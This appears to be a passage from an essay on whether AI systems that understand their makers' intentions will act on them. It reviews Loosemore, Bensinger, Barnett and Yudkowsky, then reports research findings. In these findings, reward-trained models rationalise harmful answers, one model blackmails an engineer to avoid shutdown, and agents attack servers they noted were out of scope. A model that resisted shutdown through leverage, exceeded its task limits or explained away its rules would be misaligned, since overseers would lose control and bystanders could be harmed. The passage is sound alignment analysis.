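GPT-4 presumably understood what "sycophantic" means. Some people have argued that intelligence would solve the whole problem, because a sufficiently clever machine would understand what its makers wanted. Richard Loosemore made the most detailed case for this in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2014). He was responding to stories in which a machine meant to make people happy forces everyone onto a dopamine drip.

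Loosemore considered such a machine incoherent because it would have to be clever enough to overpower humanity and yet believe that benevolence could include doing something to people violently against their will. He argued that a machine as intelligent as its creators would know that its concepts were imprecise and that its reasoning could go wrong. If its engineers protested at the drip, it ought to suspect a mistake. He thought the stories seemed plausible only because the machine in them treats every conclusion as infallible.

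Loosemore also proposed safeguard code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected to a similar idea on the grounds that a machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved of its plans. Loosemore replied that the machine would have to check with them before rewiring their brains, too. In his view, the objection works only if designers put efficiency above checking, which they needn't do.

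The usual reply is that a machine can know what its makers meant and have no reason to act on it. Rob Bensinger made this argument in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Similarly, people understand that evolution produced sexual desire because it led to children, but they use contraception anyway, and learning more biology wouldn't make them want larger families.

Loosemore's machine would check for a mistake only if its goal were to do what its engineers wanted. The checking code is meant to ensure that it has this goal, so under his proposal somebody still has to build the goal in. He was right that this is logically possible. But developers of language models can't write the goal as a line of code. They have to train for it, using the examples and scores described above.

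Loosemore expected machines that weigh many soft constraints at once, as he thought human minds do, to behave more safely than machines that derive conclusions from explicit goal statements. Language models are closer to the first kind, and they usually interpret everyday requests sensibly, which fits his prediction.

### Barnett and the value function

Earlier writers on AI risk had stressed how hard it would be to write down a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would. In "Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument" (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because someone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement about as good as a thoughtful person's. He thought this should make people more optimistic about specifying values.

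Barnett argued that people now had a usable function for human values, which a developer could in principle use to train or direct another system. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values, or that earlier writers had expected machines never to understand them. Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the older argument, in which the hard part had always been getting human values into a machine's preferences. Being able to predict human judgements, he argued, didn't give a machine those values.

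Part of this dispute is about what people meant years earlier, which matters less than whether the function works. Graders' scores can teach models rules. Khursheed and colleagues used one Claude model to grade answers against their constitutions, and the models trained on its scores adopted even arbitrary preferences, such as a liking for six particular cheeses. But the graders in Zhang and colleagues' experiment often disagreed about the Model Spec, so one document yields several functions. A system that searches hard for high scores could also find answers that a grader rates too highly. Yudkowsky's wishes and the garden robot illustrate this danger.

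### Models that know the rule and break it

Training can make a model break a rule it can still state. After teaching models their constitutions, Khursheed and colleagues trained them further with rewards for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 percent of such requests before this training and 82 percent after 60 steps. The models with constitutions gave harmful answers to 60 percent after 60 steps, but had caught up with the original model by 120 steps.

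In 92 percent of their harmful answers, these models first reasoned that their rules didn't apply. One called a shiv "just a small weapon". Another justified helping with credit-card fraud by calling it "non-lethal crime". The model without a constitution reasoned this way in only 34 percent of its harmful answers. Showing the trained models the constitution again fell far short of restoring their refusals.

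The rule prohibited only "serious" harm, which left the models some room for interpretation. But a more exact rule might not have helped much, because the model with no constitution learned to give harmful answers about as often, usually without offering any excuse. The experiment is also artificial, because the researchers deliberately rewarded the behaviour, whereas developers would normally do so only by accident. The constitutions retained some benefit when the researchers instead rewarded cheating on programming tasks, as the models that had them still cheated about half as often as the original model on a set of unrelated text tasks.

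Kutasov and colleagues' tests contain a similar case. Before the new training, one model wrote in its reasoning that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but it went ahead because its instructions had given it a goal that it couldn't pursue if somebody shut it down. The researchers also found that models trained on the constitution answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models could evidently describe what the character in the document believes without fully answering as that character.

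Khursheed and colleagues mention two incidents from 2026 that occurred outside such experiments. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the agents had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope. A failure to understand the limits of the task does not easily explain that attack. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. The outcome would have been the same whether the model was honestly mistaken or had found a convenient excuse.

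Suppose tests show that a new model doesn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. The model may have misunderstood the limits, or it may have understood them and exceeded them anyway, and the test results alone wouldn't show which. Stating the limits more clearly might fix a misunderstanding, but it would do little good if the model already understood them. In that case, the developer would have to change what the training rewards.
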